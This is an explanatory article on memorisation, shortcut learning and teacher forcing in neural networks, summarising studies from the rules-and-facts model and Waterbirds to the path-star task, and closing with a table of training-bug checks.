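A network can also memorise examples and learn a rule at the same time. English speakers do both when they use a rule to form "jumped" from "jump" but memorise "went" as the past tense of "go". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová built a mathematically solvable model of this in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (*Physical Review X*, November 2026).

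Each input is a list of d random numbers. Most training labels follow a rule, the sign of a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. The remaining fraction ε are coin flips, which stand for facts that can't be derived from anything else. The training data does not mark which labels are random. The model's error is measured separately on new inputs that follow the rule and on the coin-flip examples from training.

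A linear model, with one weight per input number, cannot do well on both the rule and the facts. If its weights match the rule exactly, it gets half the facts wrong, because each fact's label is a coin flip that agrees with the rule half the time. Changing the regularisation strength only reduces errors on one by increasing errors on the other.

Farné and colleagues then studied kernel regression, which predicts a label by comparing the input with every training example and adding up their weighted influence. In their setting, every similarity measure they consider behaves like

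$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

where ρ is the overlap between two inputs, scaled so that an input's overlap with itself is about 1. If d is 10,000, two unrelated inputs have an overlap of about 0.01, and its square is only 0.0001. The squared term therefore has almost no effect on new inputs but acts at full strength when a training example returns, which makes it a place to store exceptions. The plain ρ term is small for any one pair, but it adds up consistently over thousands of examples and carries the rule.

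The best balance between the two terms depends on the share of facts. With a squared-error loss it is

$$\frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2} = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

which comes to 0.94 when 10% of the examples are facts and 1.45 when 20% are. At this balance, the model recalls every fact and also has the lowest rule error that any of these kernels can reach with this loss. With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, its rule error is 20.8%, against 20.1% for the best method that could exist. If the storage term is weaker, reaching the lowest rule error requires regularisation that makes the model forget some facts. If it is stronger, the model keeps the facts but learns the rule less well.

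These kernel models fall further behind the best possible method as the amount of data grows. Once there is enough data, using four times as many examples halves their rule error, while the best possible method would cut it to a quarter. Farné and colleagues do not establish whether some network could learn the rule that fast and still remember the facts.

They also tried the idea on photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels on pictures of cars, which made up 1,228 of the 6,144 training images. With fixed random features, the version with the lowest test error on cats and dogs got a substantial share of the car labels wrong. With features learned by a four-layer network, the version with the lowest test error still reproduced every car label. The experiment does not show how training produces such features or that the extra layers are responsible.

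*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* studies a similar mixture in which a model learns to rank items. If A outranks B and B outranks C, the model should infer that A outranks C, except for one pair that breaks the order.

A model can therefore fit its training data perfectly, random labels included, and still generalise well or, as the random-label experiment showed, not at all. It stores true exceptions and labelling mistakes in the same way because it cannot distinguish between them.

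### Image generators that start to copy

In diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, memorising and generalising do conflict. Such a model learns to recover training images from copies with random noise added. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps.

Marion and Wu point out that the lowest possible training loss belongs to a model that reproduces its training images. The reason is visible in the best possible guess at the clean image behind a noisy one, z, when the training images x_i are the only candidates:

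$$\hat{x}(z) = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - x_i\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

Here s is the amount of noise, and the weights w_i add up to one. When s is large, many training images contribute and the guess is a blurred average. As s shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to the closest training image, so the final steps of generation produce a copy of it.

Practical image generators mostly produce new pictures, and Tony Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*. They found that the number of training steps a model needs to produce good samples hardly depends on the size of the data set. Copying begins later, after a number of steps proportional to the number of training images. In an invented example, if copying started at step 100,000 with 1,000 images, it would start at step 100 million with a million images. The period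 in which the model makes good, original pictures therefore grows with the data, and developers of large models usually stop training long before it ends. Bonnaire and colleagues also found that above a certain data set size, which depends on the model, copying does not occur however long training lasts.

Marion and Wu checked when copying begins on CIFAR-10, using between 2,048 and 16,384 training images. When they rescaled training time by the number of images, the curves for different data sets coincided until copying began, as the theory predicts. Larger networks started copying sooner, but they also produced better images before that point. More data and a bigger model both improve quality, but more data delays copying while a bigger model brings it forward, so the ratio of model size to data size is too simple a guide.

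Their experiments also show a weakness in the usual quality scores, which measure how closely a batch of generated images resembles a reference collection. The scores were almost the same whether the reference was the training images or the test images, even as the model went from making new pictures to copying its training images. A set of copies resembles the test images about as well as the training images do.

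*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) shows the effect of data size using a diffusion model trained on points from a circle. With two points, the model stores each one separately and generates only those. With about nine, it also generates a few fixed points that are not in the data. With 1,000, it generates points all around the circle. Pham finds the same progression in image datasets, where larger networks need more images before they stop copying.

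Held-out loss can reveal the change. Marion and Wu take the point where test loss separates from training loss as the start of memorisation. But an individual image's loss may be a very poor guide to whether the model trained on that image. Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, trained a closely related kind of generator on half of CIFAR-10's training images and held out the other half. Losses varied so much from image to image that the typical ranges for the two halves overlapped almost completely throughout training. An average over 25,000 images can still detect a difference far too small to tell which half any one image came from.

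Rao and Moyer could still identify many of the training images with a better test. They mixed an image with several samples of noise, averaged the model's predictions and measured how far the average was from the original. Simple images give small errors whether or not the model was trained on them, so Rao and Moyer divided the error by the size of the image as a compressed JPEG file. Given one training image and one held-out image, this score identified the training image 85% of the time on CIFAR-10, 79% on a set of house numbers and 93% on TinyImageNet, a varied collection of photographs. With a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of held-out images, it identified 28%, 16% and 50% of the training images, respectively.

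The signal was strongest near an even mixture of image and noise. In this type of generator, the input is t × image + (1 − t) × noise, and the network must predict image − noise. If image and noise are independent and on the same scale, the covariance of input and target is proportional to t − (1 − t), which is zero at t = 0.5. No linear rule helps at that point, so stored details about particular training images can reduce the loss more. When Rao and Moyer trained on fewer mixtures near the midpoint and more near the ends, memorisation slowed considerably and the generated images were as good or better.

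## Shortcuts: cues that predict the answer in training but are not the skill

Held-out loss can expose memorised answers but not a shortcut, which, like adding without carrying, also works on new inputs of the same kind.

Suppose a model has to answer yes-or-no questions, with each answer correct half the time, and some cue agrees with the correct answer in 95% of the training examples. A model that knows nothing gives both answers a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If it learns only the cue, the best it can do is give the answer that the cue suggests a probability of 0.95. Its loss is then

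−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.199 nats.

The model has achieved 71% of the possible reduction in loss without learning the skill. Its results on new data depend entirely on how the cue behaves there:

| Test data | Accuracy | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training data | 95% | 0.199 |
| Cue unrelated to the answer | 50% | 1.52 |
| Cue always wrong | 0% | 3.00 |

The generalisation gap is zero on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. When the cue is unrelated to the answer, the loss is more than twice that of guessing, because the model makes confident predictions and half of them are wrong.

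The term shortcut learning comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers varied the positions. It had learned to classify the shapes by position, a rule that nothing in the training data contradicted. Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller.

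Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays by recognising the hospital, for example from a metal marker on the scan, and using how common pneumonia was there. It did much worse on scans from other hospitals. Collecting more data often doesn't help, because the new data can contain the same cue. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a network trained on more of them can still rely on the grass.

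### Why training favours the cue

A small calculation shows how a cue can hold back the skill. Let the correct answer y be +1 or −1, and let the model add up two inputs, the cue c and the output r of the right rule:

$$s = w_c\,c + w_r\,r, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-ys}}$$

Here p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. The rule is always right, so every example pushes its weight w_r upwards, with a force of 1 − p. Before training, p is 0.5 everywhere and the average push is 0.5. Once the model has learned the cue, p is 0.95 on most examples and 0.05 on the exceptions, so the average push is

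0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095.

Learning the cue has removed about four fifths of the gradient that would teach the rule. Half of what remains comes from the exceptions, although they are only 5% of the data. If the network memorises them, that half disappears too.

This tiny model would still rely more on the rule than on the cue, because it receives the rule as a ready-made input and the rule's initial gradient is slightly larger (0.5 against 0.45). A real network has to build the rule from several computations, while a cue such as a green background is available almost at once.

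Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple features first. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) tested it on artificial data in which one simple feature and several complex ones all predicted the label. A feature counted as simpler if a classifier using it alone needed fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. The trained networks still ranked the examples perfectly when all the complex features were scrambled, but could only guess when the simple one was. This held for three types of network, and adding further complex features made no difference. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra et al., 2023) later defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

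The shrinking gradient is called gradient starvation, a name that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, define it precisely. Feature i starves feature j if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

where s_i is the strength of feature i in the training data and z_j* is how strongly the trained network responds to feature j. In other words, making one feature stronger makes the network use the other one less. They proved that this happens with cross-entropy loss when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly. The proof covers a task with two classes and a very wide network, whose output changes almost linearly with its parameters.

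They also give an example with points in a plane. When a straight line could not separate the two classes, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points made a straight line just sufficient, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and its loss still fell almost to zero. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary. What did restore it was a penalty on large outputs:

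$$L = \sum_i \ln\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$$

In this formula, s_i is the network's output for example i. The penalty raises the loss when the network is extremely confident, so examples the network already fits using the first feature still produce a gradient for learning the second.

Starvation can help prevent overfitting by making the model ignore weaker features, provided the dominant feature also predicts the answer in the data the model is later used on. It can also be temporary. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) tracks a transformer learning code and finds that the gradients for variable names stay small early in training, even though the model's errors about variables are large. These gradients rise sharply after the model has learned surface features such as equals signs and semicolons.

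### Birds and their backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image data set called Waterbirds, in which a network must classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds and the background usually predicts the answer. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land.

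A standard image network eventually classified every training image correctly. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but its accuracy in the worst group was only 60.0%. The average barely reflects poor accuracy in a small group, since a network that got every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right would still score 98.8%.

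The network relied most heavily on the background early in training. After one epoch, its average accuracy was already 93.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Further training raised worst-group accuracy to 60.0%, so the network learned something about birds. It also memorised many of the exceptions, since its accuracy was 100% on training images but 60% on test images.

Once a network has memorised the exceptions, its training loss is close to zero in every group. Splitting the training loss into groups would therefore not have exposed the shortcut, although splitting it by digit did reveal the problem in the multiplication model. The split has to use held-out data with enough examples of the rare combinations.

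The remedy that Sagawa and colleagues propose, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$L = \max_g L_g$$

This method has little effect if the network can drive every group's training loss to zero, so they combined it with strong regularisation or early stopping. When both methods were carefully tuned in the same way, worst-group accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for standard training, but average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

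### Features that the network learns but does not use

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that the standard network had often learned properly what the birds look like. They trained networks on their own versions of the bird images, then tested them with the birds on plain grey. When the background matched the bird in 95% of training images, the network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with ordinary backgrounds and 93.7% with grey ones. For a network trained only on matching backgrounds, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

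They then replaced the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each answer. They trained the new layer on a small set of images in which all the groups were equally common, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracies with those of standard training and group DRO.

| Task | Misleading cue | Standard training | Group DRO | New last layer |
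|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Whether the person is a man or a woman | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| How two sentences relate | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a group, such as Muslims | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy on the bird images fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps identify the birds when most appear where expected.

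The bird networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned useful features from it. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture below. When both the digit and the lower picture predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks relied on the digit and got every example wrong in the worst group, where the two disagreed. A new last layer could still use the lower picture if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the label in only 99% of training examples, the new layer could use the lower picture in all these cases.

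This fits the calculation above, in which the rule's gradient is about 0.02 when the cue is right 99% of the time and almost zero when the cue is always right. A few exceptions to the cue can be enough for a network to learn the right feature, even if it still relies mainly on the cue.

Retraining the last layer is not always enough. Image networks often classify objects by texture rather than shape. On images where the two conflict, a standard network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that last-layer retraining did much worse on coloured digits when the examples within a rare group changed between training and testing.

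### Logic problems that give away their answers

In a reasoning task, the cue can be a statistical property of the problem that few people would notice. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on simple logic problems. Each problem gives facts about a person, such as "Alice is smart", and rules, such as "If smart and cautious, sad". The model has to decide whether a further statement follows, which can take up to six reasoning steps.

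BERT has the capacity for this. When the researchers set its parameters by hand so that it applied the rules one step per layer, it solved every problem of up to ten steps. They then tested whether training would find an equally general solution.

The training problems came from two methods. The rules-first method draws facts and rules at random, then works out the answer. The answers-first method sets which statements are true, then draws rules consistent with that choice. Both methods can produce any problem in the class, and a model that reasons correctly should do well on either set.

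| Training problems | Test problems | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 66.9% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

Training on both kinds together gave high scores on both. But when the researchers changed the answers-first method slightly so that true statements had more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%.

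One cue was the number of rules, because a problem with more rules is more likely to contain a chain of them that proves the statement. In the rules-first data, the statement was true in about half the problems with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues made a new training set in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for problems with up to 80 rules. A model trained on it scored 68.1% on six-step answers-first problems, up from 57.3%, so this cue explains part of the failure but not most of it.

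Removing all such cues is impractical. If a share p of the problems with some property are true, balancing true and false problems means keeping only 2(1 − p) of the originals. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% were true, so the researchers would have to generate about 5.5 times as many. Also fixing the average length of the rules raised the factor to 20, and fixing the number of rules as well raised it to about 56.

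The conclusion that BERT had not learned to reason is slightly too strong. The rules-first model stayed at 96% or higher on answers-first problems of up to three steps, so it had probably learned something fairly general about short chains. BERT also has to answer in a single pass, whereas many newer models write out intermediate steps, although doing so does not rule out shortcuts. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports that models trained on worked arithmetic relied more on skipping steps when a number in the problem was a clue to the answer.

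### Shortcuts in large language models

Larger language models still learn shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on facts about people, places, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact, such as a person's occupation, always appeared in its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on the same facts written in another type's pattern.

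| Model size | Usual pattern | Another type's pattern | Usual type, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 42% | 53% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 75% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 84% |

The larger models handled rewording better, but they did no better when a sentence used another type's pattern. All three were also at least 90% accurate when the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, so the sentence no longer expressed the fact.

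This is a harsh test because the pattern predicted the type of fact perfectly in training. But a similar weakness appeared with an existing set of training instructions. When judging whether a message was positive or negative, OLMo-2 7B scored 85% with synonyms in templates where it had answered correctly before, and 48% in other templates. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, scored 69% and 36%, though it is unclear whether it was trained on those instructions.

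Planted cues of another kind gave similar results. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on instructions, with a misleading cue in 90% of the examples. On one task, the models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters scored 33.8%, 33.4% and 31.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 35.8%, 37.2% and 38.2% after training on preferred and rejected answers. The largest model, more than 20 times the size of the smallest, scored slightly lower than it with the first method and slightly higher with the second.

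These cues can arise by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looks for accidental cues in post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Developers assemble the data for these stages from many separate collections, and a model can learn to associate a collection's style with the behaviour it teaches. For example, when a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, whether 5+8=13, it replied "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." In 20 attempts at each wording, it rejected 2+5=7 every time when the question began "Is it correct that" and never when it began "Is it true that".

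Claude's training data are not public, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model. Its data included about 250 examples that correct false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model had learned to deny true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers trained new models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that confirmed true claims, the models denied fewer true facts, which is good evidence that the examples caused the error.

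Such cues can also distort measurements of capability. In one experiment, researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions, without changing their content, in a style that Tülu 3's training data used for tasks with short answers. Tülu 3 wrote 70% less and its accuracy fell by 14%, while another model, Qwen2-7B, hardly changed. The style had led Tülu 3 to skip the working, so its score on the rewritten questions understated its ability to reason.

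Murray and colleagues measured three accidental cues in the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu 3, which share the same fine-tuning data. The smallest version followed the cues most consistently, but every version had learned them and there was no clear trend with size. Their search also found misplaced behaviour in leading commercial models of late 2025. The search deliberately concentrates on prompts that cause these failures, so its results do not show how common they are in ordinary use. Adding the long instructions that Anthropic normally gives its Claude models made the failures much rarer.

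Models that work with images also rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the leading models often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not seen, but lowered their overall performance.

Scale can therefore weaken some shortcuts, but these experiments provide no evidence that it removes them. A larger model still has to fit the same data, and using a cue that works on that data still lowers the loss. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* that ordinary training metrics make it hard to find examples that encourage shortcuts, because those examples lower the loss so efficiently.

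Correcting a shortcut after training usually requires knowing what the cue is. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite each input with the cue changed, then take a weighted average of the main model's predictions. Their best method comes close to fine-tuning on data in which the cue is balanced. However, they prove that the ideal weights depend on the original training data and in general cannot be calculated from the trained model and unlabelled test inputs alone.

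## Help that exists only in training: given answers, leaked labels and mismatched formats

A shortcut keeps working as long as new inputs contain the same cue, but other kinds of help are present throughout training and absent whenever the model is used. Held-out loss is usually measured with the same help, so both loss curves can look good while the model fails on the kind of problem it was trained on. One source of such help is part of standard language model training.

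### Teacher forcing

Suppose the correct answer to a question Q consists of the tokens A, B and C. The training program feeds the model the question and answer together, and a causal mask stops each position from using later tokens. The model predicts all three answer tokens in a single pass.

| Prediction | What the model has in training | What it has in use |
|---|---|---|
| First token | Q | Q |
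| Second token | Q, A | Q and its own first token |
| Third token | Q, A, B | Q and its own first two tokens |

If the model gives A a probability of only 1%, the loss on that token is high, but the model still receives the correct A as input when it predicts B. This is called teacher forcing. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

*Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) describes teacher forcing as the implicit standard for today's language models. Training this way is fast because the model can make all its predictions in parallel. However, *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) formalizes a mismatch between training, which checks each prediction after a correct beginning, and use, where the final answer has to be right after the model has written everything before it.

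### A path with one real choice

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which this mismatch is as damaging as possible. The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central node and random numbers as node names. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then gives the central node and the end of one arm. The model must write out the path between them.

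For example, suppose one arm runs 5 → 31 → 8 → 60, another runs 5 → 12 → 44 → 27, and the goal is 27. The answer is 5, 12, 44, 27. When the model predicts 44 in training, it already has the correct 12, so it only needs to look up the connection that starts at 12. It can find 27 the same way. This lookup doesn't work for 12, because two connections start at 5, and the model has to trace the path back from 27 to choose between them. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup trick the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary movements.

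Now take five arms and an answer of five nodes, including the centre. A model that picks an arm at random and looks up the rest gives the first node after the centre a probability of 1/5 and every other node a probability close to 1. Its loss is

(0 + ln 5 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.32 nats per token.

Guessing evenly among 100 node names would give a loss of 4.61 nats, so this model has achieved 93% of the possible reduction. It gets 84% of tokens right on average under teacher forcing, but solves 20% of cases when it has to write the path itself.

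Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows the share of complete paths that GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, got right after standard training and after two repairs. Path lengths include the centre.

| Graph | Chance of picking the right arm | Standard training | Path in reverse order | Given answer hidden |
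|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

A small transformer and Mamba, a recurrent network, were both trained from scratch and also did no better than chance after standard training. To check that the models were using the lookup trick, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first node. On five-arm graphs, the models followed the arm starting at that node to its end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

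The training loss continued to fall below 0.32, and the models eventually reached 100% accuracy on the training graphs by memorising which arm was right in each. A choice among five arms takes 2.3 bits, so 200,000 graphs require about 464,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that is less than 1% of the capacity of the small transformer, which has roughly 21 million parameters. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) repeated the experiment, and held-out loss diverged from training loss in every run.

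The first node is hard to learn because it soon becomes the only source of gradient. Once the model has learned the lookup trick, its loss on the later nodes is almost zero. To get the first node right, it must chain several lookups backwards from the goal, and one wrong step makes the result no better than a guess. If there were ten possible operations at each of four steps, only one of 10,000 combinations would lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that the search is much shorter if the model tends to repeat one operation at every step, since only ten candidates then remain.

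In a control experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to predict only the first node and scored 18.9% on five-arm graphs. The lookup trick therefore does harm because the model no longer learns anything about the path from the later nodes, not because the trick interferes directly with learning the first node.

Both repairs restore that lesson. One has the model write the path from the goal back to the centre, so each node has only one possible predecessor and simple lookups solve the whole task. The other replaces the given answer with dummy tokens, so the model has to predict every node from the prompt alone. Trained this way, GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes first and worked backwards. This training is harder, though. GPT-2 Large failed on the longest paths and on graphs with 20 arms, and the models trained from scratch failed on almost every graph. On three-digit addition, a more ordinary task,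 a small transformer needed fewer training examples with either repair than with standard training.

### When standard training can learn the task

Later work shows that the failure depends on details of the task. In 2024, Frydenlund kept teacher forcing but listed each arm's connections in order and put the question before the graph. A transformer then learned the task in all 11 runs, even with five arms. Either change alone helped less reliably or not at all.

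Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, went back to shuffled connections and generated new graphs throughout training, which rules out memorising them. Standard training still failed, even on graphs with nine nodes. But it succeeded on small graphs after any of several changes:

- hiding or replacing some of the given nodes
- training on graphs whose arms branch like trees
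- asking for a node partway along an arm
- mixing arms of different lengths

Asking for nearer nodes and mixing lengths both help, even though they leave the lookup trick fully available, so blocking the trick is not essential. Frydenlund argues that they help by giving the model practice on smaller versions of the problem. A model that can trace a path back two steps has learned part of how to trace it back four. None of the changes worked reliably as the graphs grew.

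*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) had similar success with more varied graphs. A transformer trained on an even mixture of search depths up to 12 steps was almost perfect at those depths. It also worked at 13 and 14 steps, but no further.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, again removed the easier problems by training each model at a single depth, with the first node as its only target. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to look ahead three steps but failed at four. This agrees with Bachmann and Nagarajan's results, since their shortest paths had four nodes after the centre. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, both far larger, reached five steps. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, reached seven with its written reasoning switched off.

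These limits concern finding the method more than carrying it out. No model trained directly on paths of six, seven or eight steps beat chance, but some that had learned on shorter paths did so at up to eight steps. When the training data included a written trace back from the goal, models solved 20-step problems after only 20 parameter updates. In a related result, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a two-layer transformer learns a general search method that works on new graphs when it is trained on suitably chosen examples of written-out searches, including dead ends and backtracking.

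In Xu and colleagues' experiments, validation accuracy first rises to one over the number of arms, as the model learns to name any neighbour of the centre. It then either climbs to 100% or stays at that level while the model memorises its training graphs. A long stall at exactly the accuracy of picking an arm at random is therefore a useful warning that the model may be memorising.

The task is much easier when the model stores the graph in its parameters. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained models to memorise the connections of one fixed graph and, in the same run, to predict the first node of 75% of its paths. On the remaining paths, the models predicted the first node with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. The models represented nodes on the same arm by similar lists of numbers,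 so they could pick an arm with one comparison instead of a chain of lookups. The failure thus applies to graphs that the model has to read from the prompt.

Another remedy is to have the model predict several upcoming tokens at once. It cannot predict the token two places ahead by a simple lookup because the node in between is missing. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that adding this one prediction raised accuracy on two-arm graphs from 50% to 100%. It also usually helped on trees that branch at every node, where the lookup doesn't work, so its benefit goes beyond preventing the lookup. Predicting seven tokens at once raised accuracy on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, from 10.4% to 87.5%, but on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

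The benefit depends on the method and the graph. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model trained to predict four tokens at once failed on graphs with five arms, while one trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them perfectly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that several methods of predicting extra tokens made ordinary next-token prediction significantly worse.

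Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that teacher forcing also harms story writing, because an author must plan the ending before writing the beginning. They did not test this. Frydenlund doubts that the problem is nearly as severe in complex tasks, since small changes are enough to make the path task learnable.

### Errors that compound

An older criticism of next-token prediction concerns small errors that add up while the model writes. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is

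1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

This argument assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well. In the path task, it has not learned to predict the first node. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node, a small transformer completed paths of up to 40 nodes with hardly any loss of accuracy.

The two problems also need different remedies. A program that checks the output and backs up after a mistake can correct occasional errors, but Bachmann and Nagarajan say that no such program can rescue a model that never learned to plan. Their claim is too strong for a graph with five arms, where rejecting wrong paths and trying again would succeed after five attempts on average. But if a task had ten such choices in a row and only the finished answer could be checked, it would take nearly ten million attempts on average.

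Errors can also make further errors more likely. A model trained only on correct beginnings has never practiced continuing from a wrong one, a problem called exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that such a model never learns to recover from failure. A common remedy, scheduled sampling, replaces some of the given tokens in training with the model's own predictions.

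Fahes and colleagues use a gentler version, blending each given token with an average of all tokens, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities at that point. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gemma2-2B scored 44.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 46.4% with scheduled sampling and 49.3% with blending. All seven models they tried improved on this test. Feeding the blended tokens back through the model more than a few times should resemble real generation more closely, but it gave worse results, so a closer match with use may explain only part of the gain.

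Replacing given nodes with random ones was one of the changes that let Frydenlund's models learn the path task on small graphs. This is a crude form of the idea behind scheduled sampling. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not expect such methods to help with the task, because they assume an accurate next-token predictor.

### Faults in the data or code

Programming and data errors can also give a model help that is available only in training. Comparing teacher-forced predictions with free generation on the training examples quickly exposes many of these errors.

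Greedy generation always takes the most probable next token. If the model's top choice under teacher forcing is correct at every position of a training answer, greedy generation should reproduce that answer exactly. The first token is right, so the second prediction has the same context as in training, and the same holds for every later token. If the generated answer is wrong, compounding errors cannot be the cause. Apart from rounding differences when two tokens are almost tied, something must differ between the training code and the generation code.

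This test cannot detect a model that has only memorised its examples. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models would pass it on their training graphs and fail on new ones, so free generation also needs testing on held-out examples.

| Fault | Sign in the loss curves | Quickest check |
|---|---|---|
| The input contains the label | Training and held-out loss both fall to an implausibly low value | Print a few inputs beside their targets |
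| The attention mask lets the model see ahead | The same, but generated text is poor | Change the last token of an input; earlier predictions should stay the same |
| The loss counts padding | The loss falls steeply at first and depends on how much padding a batch contains | Add more padding to a batch; the loss should stay the same |
| The loss counts the prompt | The average falls while answers hardly improve | Compute the loss on answer tokens alone |
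| Training and held-out sets share duplicates | Held-out loss follows training loss down, even after many epochs | Compare held-out loss on items with and without a close match in the training set |
| The prompt template differs in use | Both curves look normal | Compare the exact tokens that the training code and the live system produce for the same question |

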